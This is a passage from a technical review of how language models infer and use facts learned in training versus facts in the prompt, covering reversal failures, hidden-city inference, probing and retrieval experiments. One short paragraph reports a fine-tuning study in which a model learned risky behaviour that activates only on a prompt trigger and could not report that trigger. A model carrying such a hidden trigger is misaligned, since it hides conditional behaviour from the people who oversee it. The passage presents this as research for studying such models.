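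In one version of the world, related entities shared so many attributes that a model could often guess a missing fact about one entity from what it knew about the others. Ordinary models did fairly well there, even on reversals, where similar models had scored close to zero in a simpler test. In the other version, the wrong options came from the same branch of the tree as the right one, so they had similar attributes. Accuracy fell, even for models that had the relevant documents in their prompts, but these models had a clearer lead over the others than in the first version.

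Models can therefore use association to pass tests that look like tests of inference, including some with two steps. Association explains less of their success with the unnamed cities. A model may identify City 50337 because its distances resemble those of Paris, but to notice that resemblance it must combine many numbers, which is most of the task.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, show that the same mechanism can produce both true and false conclusions. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people. For example, everyone who lived in Paris also spoke French, but the training data stated the language for only a fifth of the people, and the models had to infer it for the rest. Other datasets paired facts arbitrarily, so that everyone in a given country might use the same programming language.

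The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability that each model gave them, with 0 as the top rank. The right answer would average 4.5 in a random ranking and 2 in a ranking based only on which kind of answer was needed. For real pairs of city and language, the average rank ranged from 0 to 0.13. For arbitrary pairs of country and programming language, it ranged from 0.15 in OLMo-7B to 3.63 in Qwen-2-7B. Some models learned an arbitrary rule almost as well as a real one, from as few as four complete examples of each pair.

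Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which is a little harsh, since the rule held without exception in the training data and a person might well have drawn the same conclusion. But real documents contain many coincidences, and a model that treats them all as rules will produce false claims.

One analysis of a one-layer transformer traces this behaviour to the same preference for simple tables that makes the identity bridge work. Suppose the data states that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. Linking Raul to French makes the rows for the two people identical, so training tends to add the link. If Alice wrote Java instead of speaking French, training would tend to link Raul to Java.

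### One added direction

Models can pick up general traits from narrow training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites several earlier examples, including a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then generally behaved as if it lived in that century. Such cases suggest that fine-tuning may shift the whole network towards one concept.

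In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in Gemma 3 12B (2025). They used the tasks with unnamed cities and functions, and another in which a model learns to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and must then describe its own attitude to risk. They fine-tuned a single layer with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

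The researchers then measured what the additional weights contributed at 20 tokens of a training prompt and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all these contributions lay along the same line. The fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers to add to the model's activations. For the model trained to play safe, the ten words most closely aligned with the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet".

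Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector directly, with no other change to the model. It did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of, for example, Tokyo that many parts of the network can use, and that training finds a vector that moves the code name's representation towards it. The model would then be able to answer questions about the country and the food without further learning.

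This makes the achievement seem smaller, since the model learns one new pointer to an old concept and leaves the rest of its knowledge unchanged. Training still involves inference, because it has to find the right pointer from scattered evidence. The hypothesis also has gaps. The learned vectors were not much like the difference between the model's activations for the real name and the code name, and repeated runs produced quite different vectors. With LoRA applied to every layer, the model hardly generalised on cities and functions, so the explanation covers a restricted form of training that may differ from what happened in GPT-3.5.

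On a fourth task, models learned to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. A single vector was enough to produce this behaviour, but neither it nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

### Facts that models could not compare

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that comparing two birth years was difficult for a model, though it should be easier than combining thousands of distances. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B (2023) on the birth years of invented people and on statements about which of them were born in the same year. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without written reasoning.

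| Question | Guessing | Facts in separate documents | Facts in one document | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were two people born in the same year, given both years? | 50 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 100 |
| When was a person born, given someone born in the same year? | 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Were two people born in the same year, given that each shares a birth year with a third? | 50 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 89.3 |

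Four other models with 7 to 13 billion weights gave similar results. With ten thousand examples of the required inference about other people, Llama scored only 2.5 to 9.5 points above guessing.

Hu and colleagues then trained Llama to write out the relevant facts before it answered. Accuracy on the first question rose to 93.5 per cent, so the model had stored the birth years and could compare them after writing them out. Accuracy on the other two questions stayed close to chance, because the model never wrote down the right linking person. The researchers connect this failure with the reversal curse. The form of the training data may also have contributed, since the statements about shared birth years were answers to questions that already named both people. Those examples gave the model little practice in producing one name from the other.

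These results come from small models and facts learned in fine-tuning. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) could usually add two numbers recalled from pretraining without first writing anything down, so at least some language models can compare stored facts.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

The amount of evidence may explain when models make these inferences. Thousands of documents gave evidence about each hidden city, whereas a reversed fact or a link in a two-hop chain depends on a single statement. But the number of documents cannot be all that matters, because the experiments on reversal and on chains of invented facts used 30 paraphrases of every fact. Those paraphrases repeat one observation, while the documents about City 50337 contained many different observations that are all explained by one hidden value.

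Such a value is useful during training. A network that represents City 50337 as Paris can predict all the distances better, including ones it has not yet seen, so training favours that representation. By contrast, storing a fact in reverse does not lower the loss on the forward statement. On this view, the unnamed cities are not a pure case of latent learning as Lampinen and colleagues define it, because each city's identity was relevant to the training task. Only the later questions about its name, country and food were new.

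The programs do not fit this account as well. Models saw each new function as a single piece of code, and knowing how to run it would have helped them little in predicting its text. They may have succeeded because the prompt named the function, so they could recall the code from the name, in the same order as in training. The simpler chatbot test had the same advantage. In the failures, a model usually had to produce an invented name from a description, or recall a fact about an invented name when the prompt did not include that name. GPT-3's German replies to prompts about Latent are a partial exception, since the only stated link between the company and the language was Pangolin.

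Both explanations are hypotheses that no one has tested directly. The closest test is an experiment by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*. They added new symbols to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (both 2024) and trained only the weights that represent these symbols. The training statements described relations such as "smaller than". For example, a model trained on statements that each symbol in a chain is smaller than the next should be able to conclude that the first is smaller than the fifth.

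When the training data contained only the statements that logic requires, both models averaged 45 per cent across the tests, no better than guessing. With additional statements, Llama averaged 65 per cent and Mistral 60, still without written reasoning. Both were also more accurate on pairs of symbols further apart in the chain, although these pairs need more logical steps. One would expect this if training gave each symbol a rough position on a scale, a hidden value that many statements help to determine.

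However, besides adding evidence, the additional statements balanced the number of "yes" and "no" answers, and some nearly revealed the solution, for instance by stating that the fifth symbol is not smaller than the first. A cleaner experiment would keep the wording and the balance of answers the same and vary only how many different observations bear on each hidden value.

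## Which stored facts can support a new use?

Models inferred which city "City 50337" stood for because this improved their predictions during training. For most facts, training only requires a model to reproduce the sentences that state them. A model can do this perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about those facts.

### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies with small models and invented data, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and employer's city. One began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and used "she" from then on.

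The researchers trained a GPT-2-type model with 124 million weights from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data. The model answered without written reasoning.

With one biography per person, the model could continue the biographies almost without error but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Answers about dates of birth were right more often, about a third of the time, probably because the date always came straight after the name.

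Accuracy rose when each person had several biographies with the same content.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, the model answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The model first learned facts from the questions, then gradually became able to learn facts from the biographies too.

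A fact can become easier to extract even when its own text stays the same. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general English text instead did not help, so the model seems to have learned from the celebrities how to store biographies in particular.

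### Where the network holds the attribute

To find out how the varied biographies had changed the model, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. They ran each biography through the model and, just before each of the six attributes appeared, tried to read all six from the activations.

When the model was trained on one biography per person, a probe could almost never identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name leaves out the birth date and university that this association depends on. When the model was trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

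A second set of probes received only the person's name. Across the training sets, their accuracy closely followed that of the fine-tuned models' answers. Fine-tuning could evidently extract an attribute when the model had tied it directly to the name in a form that a nearly linear classifier could read.

### Four ways to use a stored fact

Extraction is the easiest use of a fact, because the answer is the fact itself. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tests harder uses, mostly with a model trained on the five varied biographies. After fine-tuning, this model could give the date of birth for nearly everyone and the main subject of study for 98 per cent of people.

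The first task was to retrieve part of a fact, or two facts at once. Models that gave a full date of birth correctly could still do poorly when asked only for the year, which always came after the month and day in training. When every biography named the employer before the employer's city, models gave both almost perfectly in that order but did much worse when they had to start with the city.

The second task was classification, such as saying whether Anya's birth month was even. The third was comparison, such as saying whether one person's birth month came later in the year than another's. For questions about subjects of study, the researchers gave each of 100 subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score, which the model had to learn from the fine-tuning questions. When the model reasoned in writing, it named the relevant facts before answering, as in "October; September. No."

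The table gives the percentage of correct answers about people who were not in the fine-tuning questions. The models that answered directly were trained without examples of written reasoning.

| Task | Baseline | Direct, 10,000 people in fine-tuning | Direct, 50,000 people | Written reasoning, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 75.9 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
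| Which of five luckiness groups is the subject in? | 20.0 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Whose subject is luckier? | 50.5 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

Sorting 12 months into odd and even should take far fewer than 10,000 examples. In a larger version of the experiment, direct comparisons of luckiness were still barely better than chance after 2.5 million examples. Practice with written reasoning hardly improved direct answers, raising the score for comparing luckiness from 53.9 to 55 per cent. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to recall individual attributes also made almost no difference.

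These tasks resemble two-hop questions. The subject of study is the bridge between a person and a score, so writing it down first helps for the same reason.

The fourth task, inverse search, asked for a person's name from their attributes. Accuracy was near zero even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. It improved only when biographies put some attributes before the name, as expected from the experiments on the reversal curse.

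The experiment with small models shows that good recall of a fact does not guarantee any other use of it. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar gap in GPT-4 in 2023. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities they tested 99 per cent of the time, but without written reasoning it correctly compared only 71.1 per cent of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 per cent of those born between 1900 and 1910. Their conclusion that such limits might be inherent in generative language models now looks too broad, since Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) could usually add two recalled numbers without writing anything down.

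The models did do well at one new use, in which the fine-tuning questions gave every subject of study its own number. They could apply these numbers to new people without written reasoning. The task amounts to renaming each old answer, and a later experiment used the same idea to study facts that models had learned from real text.

### Active and inert facts

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) call a fact active if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and inert if a model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

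To tell the two apart, they take a relation the model already knows, such as which continent each place is in, and replace each distinct answer with a random word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune the model on the new words for some places, without mentioning continents.

| Place | Continent, never mentioned | New label | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Europe | crab | Training |
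| Italy | Europe | crab | Training |
| Tokyo | Asia | zebra | Training |
| Munich | Europe | crab | Test |

The training sentences describe a fictional novel, in which "the emblem of Italy shows the crab", so the model doesn't have to learn anything false about the real Italy. Each place appears in four wordings, and the test uses a fifth. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but memorising them wouldn't by itself lead a model to choose "crab" for Munich. To do that, the model has to connect Munich with Paris and Italy through something it learned in pretraining.

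Mehri and Schütze compare three measures for each relation:

- **Recall** is how often the original model gives the right continent after a prompt such as "Paris is located in".
- **Linear readability**, which they call "Pre-linearity", is how well a probe can predict the continent from the original model's activations at the word "Paris".
- **Generalisation** is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right animal for places it did not train on, such as Munich.

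For linear readability, the researchers first reduce the activations at one layer to a list of 16 numbers, z. The probe then computes the probability of each continent as

softmax(Wz + b),

where W and b are the weights that the probe learns. They always test the probe on places that it did not learn from.

All three measures give each answer equal weight, however many places share it. Suppose a relation had only two answers, Europe and Asia, and a probe was right about 7 of 8 European places and 1 of 2 Asian ones. Its plain accuracy would be 80 per cent, but its balanced accuracy, the average of 87.5 and 50 per cent, would be about 69 per cent. A probe that always answered Europe would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The researchers subtract this baseline, so the first probe's linear readability would be about 19 points.

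### Readability predicts more than recall does

The experiment covered 70 relations, including the city where a company has its headquarters and the population band of a town. It used 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights, among them OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the models could not reason in writing.

In all 11 models, relations that were easier to read linearly before fine-tuning generalised better after it. The table gives the range of correlations across models, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

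| Predictor of generalisation | Held constant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | Recall, number of answers, number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

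The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for. Linear readability accounts for 76 to 85 per cent of the variation in generalisation between relations, and recall accounts for 40 to 55 per cent. Recall still adds some information when readability is held constant.

The choice of arbitrary labels made little difference. In MiniCPM5-2B, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts and events, replaced the animals. Assigning the animals differently gave almost the same result.

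### What the wrong answers reveal

These correlations compare whole relations, but mistakes about individual places give more detailed evidence because each wrong animal stands for a wrong continent. If the fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect put Munich in Asia.

Mehri and Schütze analysed 37,571 such errors. They checked whether the wrong answer was among the probe's top three answers for the same subject, or among the original model's top three when asked directly. If several explanations fitted an error, they divided the credit among them. To allow for coincidence, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors.

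The fine-tuned model's wrong answer was among the probe's top three guesses in 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 8.8 per cent after shuffling. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent after shuffling. When a fine-tuned model misplaces a town, its mistake is therefore more likely to match a probe's guesses from the town's name than the original model's answers, though most mistakes don't match the probe's guesses.

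### Two learners with the same problem

This result may not be very surprising, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learn from the same places, sorted into the same groups. Only the names of the groups differ, and calling a group "Europe" or "crab" does not affect how a probe learns. Measuring linear readability is therefore close to testing the later task with a simpler learner. Recall does not involve learning from these examples, so it should predict the outcome less well.

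This could also explain some of the shared errors, since both learners may misplace a town that resembles training towns from another group. Mehri and Schütze tested one version of this idea by predicting each answer from the five most similar training subjects, but the probe explained the errors better than those predictions did. A more basic worry is that names can act as associative cues, since a town with a Japanese-sounding name is probably in Asia. Repeating the experiment with invented names in familiar styles would show how much such cues contribute.

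Earlier work also supports the idea that readability matters. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that a feature's influence after fine-tuning depends partly on how easily a probe could extract it after pretraining.

### Why some facts are readable in the first place

Linear readability could itself reflect something else, such as how often the training text stated a fact. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 relations in OLMo and GPT-J, whose training data is public. For each relation, they estimated a linear map from the subject's activations to the model's answer. They then tested whether the map could be used to change that answer, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar.

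In OLMo, success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the training data, and at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared at all. Mehri and Schütze controlled for how often the subject appeared, but not for how often it appeared with the answer. Facts that pretraining text states often may therefore be both easier to read and easier to build on, without one causing the other.

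*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OLMo-3 7B, a linear map reproduced the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5 per cent for a person's father. The researchers could partly predict such differences, without using the relation, from what the model was likely to output after a name followed by "is known for". Across 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74.

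The maps may also capture something broader than the relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found that the maps extract coarse properties, such as which country something belongs to, regardless of whether it is a city or a food.

Pretraining would have favored making such properties available, because the fact that Munich is European helps a model predict many kinds of text about the city. The animal labels are new, but the model already used the grouping behind them. This experiment, like the one with unnamed cities, is therefore not a pure test of latent learning.

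### Likely conclusions and necessary ones

Mehri and Schütze limit their claim to statistical generalisation, in which known facts make a new one likely but not certain. If Mary grew up in France and writes books in French, she is probably a native speaker, though she might not be. Similarly, the training examples don't guarantee that Munich's emblem is a crab.

Reversed facts and two-hop questions involve entailment, where the conclusion must be true if the known facts are. Linear readability may help less with these tasks. In the biography models, probes could read each person's subject of study from the name. The models could learn a new number for each subject, but they could not compare two people's subjects or find a person from their attributes. A model can therefore use a stored fact for one task but not for another.

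### What an intervention would have to show

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B (2024). Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, favour features that can't be used to change a model's answer. Mehri and Schütze used such a penalty, but they never altered what their probes read.

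To show that linear readability makes a fact active, researchers would need to change only readability. They could start with a relation that a model recalls well but a probe reads badly, and adjust the activations until the probe can read it. If recall stayed the same and the new labels generalised better, readability would be the likely cause. An equally large adjustment that sorted the places into the wrong groups should not help. Making an active relation harder to read, without harming recall, should make generalisation worse. Training on more text about the relation would not settle the question, because it could improve both recall and readability.

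The closest existing experiment is in Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They trained 278 small models on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between cities, using examples with cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and tested them on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, although all the models had done about equally well in pretraining.

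In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added the cities' true coordinates to the activations throughout training, and accuracy rose from 17 to 90 per cent. When they used shuffled coordinates, accuracy stayed at 17 per cent. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's activations, which raised accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead did not help.

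The method also helped a small language model with entailment. Yang and Park taught Pythia-160M (2023) where invented people lived and which country each city was in, then asked for the country of people whose two facts it had never combined. The model answered 22 per cent of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 26 per cent when it was also trained to keep its original activations, and 40 per cent when it was instead trained to imitate the activations of a better version of itself.

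These interventions show that how a model represents its knowledge can affect what it learns later, but they do not show that linear readability is the property responsible. Among the 278 models, the performance of a linear probe for the answer had a correlation of only 0.32 with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a good representation caused the effect.

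## Why is information more usable in the prompt than in the weights?

Many models can use a fact in a new way when the prompt states it, but not when it is only stored in their weights. GPT-3, for example, reversed statements in its prompt almost perfectly but could not reverse those it had learned in fine-tuning. Such comparisons are often uneven, because the prompt may contain one relevant statement while training covers thousands of sentences. A fairer test compares a model trained on a collection of facts with the same model given the whole collection in its prompt instead.

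### The same facts in training and in the prompt

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a dataset of invented facts or put the dataset in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because many facts appeared more than once and longer prompts confused the model. They scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave several possible answers, so it could not reason in writing. The prompt did not list these answers, so the model could not work backwards from them.

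One dataset consisted of the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments. Given a description, the model had to choose the right name over three wrong ones. It almost always succeeded with the dataset in its prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning. A model that merely lacked the link from description to name would have scored about 25 per cent by guessing. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always chose names it had been trained to predict at the end of sentences, and the right name had appeared only at the start. Wrong names that had also appeared only at the start would have made the test a cleaner measure of what the model had learned.

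The prompt had a smaller advantage for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model also became much worse at using information in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use.

The fine-tuned model did generalise in some cases. After training on pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp. It did better than chance, but much worse than when the statements were in the prompt. Word patterns may have helped, since "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" make "All X include Z" sound likely. The same pattern leads to a wrong conclusion when "some" replaces "all".

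The fine-tuned model also reversed some facts from a large hierarchy of invented categories, where other statements supported the same conclusion. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better for reversals, but it hardly helped with categories that the documents stated only one fact about.

A preliminary experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. The model had to learn an imitation of calculus in which 3x² becomes 5x⁴ and "sin" becomes "meep". With only a few examples, it generally did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. More examples made little difference in the prompt but kept improving the results of fine-tuning.

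Earlier research may have been more favourable to fine-tuning because it trained models on tasks rather than facts. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of test data. In such tests, every training example gives the model practice in the task it will later perform, whereas a sentence about an invented celebrity gives it no practice in reversing that sentence.

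### Codebooks with unused entries

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues studied the gap in small transformers trained from scratch, so knowledge from pretraining could not help or mislead them. The models did not write out any reasoning.

One benchmark consists of 4,096 invented codebooks. Each assigns a code to 40 input symbols, using some of 128 possible output symbols. Suppose that codebook 412 has only five entries:

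A → 7, B → 2, C → 9, D → 4, E → 1.

The training data contains three kinds of document about this codebook:

- a definition, which lists all five entries;
- an encoding, such as "C A B" followed by "9 7 2";
- a definition followed by an encoding.

D and E appear in every definition, but no encoding from codebook 412 uses them. Encodings from other codebooks do use them, so the model can learn how to encode these symbols in general. The table shows how the model performs after training.

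| Test for codebook 412 | Definition in the prompt? | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite the definition | No | A 7, B 2, C 9, D 4, E 1 | Succeeds |
| Encode "A C C" | No | 7 9 9 | Succeeds |
| Encode "E D E" | Yes | 1 4 1 | Succeeds |
| Encode "E D E" | No | 1 4 1 | Fails almost every time |

The model can recite that E becomes 1, and it can encode E when the definition is in the prompt, but it cannot encode E from memory. This failure is striking because the task doesn't require reversing a fact or finding a second one. The prompt names the codebook, and the definition and the encoding both go from E to 1, differing only in format.

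Naming the codebook in the prompt is not enough here, which complicates the explanation that fine-tuned models could run programs from their code alone because the prompt named the program. The models also had practice with the format, since the training data contained more than 500,000 encodings. Such practice can help in other settings. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that even a little training on one form of request improved retrieval of facts the model had never seen in that form.

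### Reversals and mazes

The simple reversals benchmark contains 20,000 facts that link 1,000 entities through 20 relations. The reverse of "dax are fiercer than fep", for example, is "fep are meeker than dax". Lampinen and colleagues included the reverse of all but 200 facts, so the model saw about 990 reversed examples of each relation. An eighth of the documents contained a fact together with its reverse. The model learned to reverse a fact in its prompt and could recall the 200 test facts in their original direction, but it almost never produced their reverses from memory.

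The third benchmark tests action instead of recall. An agent moves through a maze of small rooms laid out in a grid and sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, the agent is told to go to 15 of them but never to the other five, which differ from maze to maze. It passes those five many times on the way to other goals. As with the thirsty rats, the test is whether the agent can go to one of them when told to.

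This benchmark had two versions. In one, the agent saw images of 3,072 mazes and learned from rewards. In the other, it saw 100 smaller mazes as text and learned to imitate the best route, one token at a time. In both versions, the agent did much worse on the five held-out objects than on the objects it had trained to find. But it did not score near zero, because an agent can find an object just by exploring.

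### Returning a past document to the prompt

If a model can use information in its prompt but not in its weights, a memory that returns the right document to the prompt should solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues tested this idea with oracle retrieval, which always supplies at least one relevant document. For example, the prompt might contain the definition of codebook 412 and a few documents about other codebooks, followed by a request to encode "E D E" with codebook 412. The model received three to seven retrieved documents, including irrelevant ones in every task except the text version of the mazes.

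The models received retrieved documents during both training and testing. The training loss excluded the tokens in these documents, so models with and without retrieval were trained to predict the same number of tokens. The models with retrieval did very well on the held-out codebook entries and reversals, while those without it failed on nearly all of them.

The retrieved documents might have helped simply because they gave the models more text to process or made each training example more varied. To test the first explanation, the researchers trained a model without retrieval on much larger batches and let it learn from all the additional tokens. To test the second, they trained another model with irrelevant documents in place of relevant ones. Neither change notably improved performance on the held-out items.

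| Training | Held-out reversals | Held-out codebook entries |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Near zero | Near zero |
| No retrieval, larger batches | No notable improvement | No notable improvement |
| Irrelevant documents retrieved | No improvement | Not tested |
| Relevant documents retrieved | High | High |
| Relevant documents retrieved, but no practice within documents | About 12% | About 6% |

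In the mazes, retrieval clearly helped the agents find held-out objects, but they remained much worse at finding these than at finding the trained ones. The researchers suggest that a route is harder to extract from memory than a single fact, because the agent has to turn the memory into a long series of moves.

The agent had a lot of help in making these smaller gains. In the text version, the researchers gave it only records that came from the same maze and contained the object it was looking for. They also found that the records had to begin at or near the agent's current starting point. With such a record, the agent still has to follow the right part of an old route, but it doesn't have to work out how that route connects to where it is now.

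The version with images had a different handicap, because its retrieved memories were internal states that the agent had stored when it first explored a maze, and its weights had changed since then. When the researchers cut the number of training mazes from 3,072 to 100, even the agent with retrieval no longer did well on held-out objects. The text version worked with 100 mazes, and the researchers do not know why the two versions differed.

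### Models have to learn to use their context

The last row of the table shows that supplying the right document is not enough. In that test, the researchers removed documents that showed information and its use together, such as those containing both a fact and its reverse. The models still received relevant documents through retrieval during training and testing, but they answered only about 12 per cent of held-out reversals and 6 per cent of held-out encodings correctly. An agent that pursued only one goal per visit to a maze, instead of five, also failed on held-out objects despite retrieval.

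Retrieval during training also placed a fact before a question that needed it, so it is not obvious why it did not teach the same skill. The connection may be easier to learn when a fact and its reverse appear in the same document, with no irrelevant documents between them. This could also explain why retrieval helped less with the artificial hierarchy of categories, whose documents contained no such clear examples.

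Experiments with other models also suggest that the choice of training examples affects how well a model uses its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned four open models with worked examples in the prompt, on tasks such as translation and writing database queries. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from related examples in the prompt at test time. Models trained with very similar examples tended to copy answers from the prompt and did worse when no close match was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

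In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts that pointed to two different answers. A nearby example suggested one, and a rule that the model had to piece together from the whole prompt gave the other. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Training on artificial documents that defined something and then asked about it made models more likely to follow the rule.

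Models may also need to learn how to combine a prompt with what they already know. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a pretrained model could recall a particular attribute of a subject when the prompt's wording specified which one to give, but did poorly when it had to infer this from examples. Fine-tuning taught it to make this inference and so recall facts it already had, even about subjects left out of the fine-tuning data.

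### What next-token training rewards

Lampinen and colleagues propose an explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because predictable text takes fewer bits to encode. Encoding a token takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and this number is the training loss in different units.

Suppose a document states "Plato taught Aristotle" and later "Aristotle's teacher was Plato". If the model assigns equal probability to 1,000 names, encoding the second "Plato" takes about 10 bits. If it uses the earlier sentence to give "Plato" a probability of 0.9, encoding it takes only about 0.15 bits. The same skill saves bits in any document that later restates something in another form, so training repeatedly rewards a general ability to use context flexibly.

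Storing the reverse of a particular fact lowers the training loss only if a training document uses that reverse without having stated the fact shortly before. The weights end up suited to the form each fact took in training, whereas the model can use facts in its prompt in many forms.

The researchers offer this explanation in an appendix and do not test it directly, but it fits one of their experiments. When they removed documents that used their own information, training rewarded flexible reading much less, and the models learned little of it.

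The network's design probably contributes too. Attention gives every layer access to the words in the prompt, whereas a stored fact may be retrievable only from one name, or only in layers that have already run by the time the fact is needed.

A comparison of network designs supports the idea that direct access to earlier words matters. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested 2025 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens. Some were transformers, which keep a separate state for every token in the prompt. Others were linear models, which summarise everything read so far in a fixed-size memory. The prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them, and the models had to answer directly.

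When nothing else was in the prompt, all the models trained on a trillion tokens were right at least 99 per cent of the time. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, the transformers with 8 billion weights stayed above 97 per cent, but the best linear model of that size fell to 68 per cent. The linear models had ample room for five birth years, so they apparently made errors because they had not learned to keep the right details and find them again.

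### A comparison with memory in the brain

The division between weights and prompt resembles one described by complementary learning systems, a theory of human and animal memory. James McClelland proposed the theory with two co-authors in 1995, and later took part in both of the 2025 studies by Lampinen and colleagues. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general patterns from many experiences. If the neocortex learned every new experience quickly, this would disrupt its earlier learning. The hippocampus can replay memories so that the neocortex absorbs them gradually.

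Lampinen and colleagues suggest another benefit of this arrangement. The neocortex may learn in a way that is tied to the task an animal was doing, as a model's weights are tied to the form of its training text. A memory of the original experience still contains details that did not matter then, such as where the water was in a maze.

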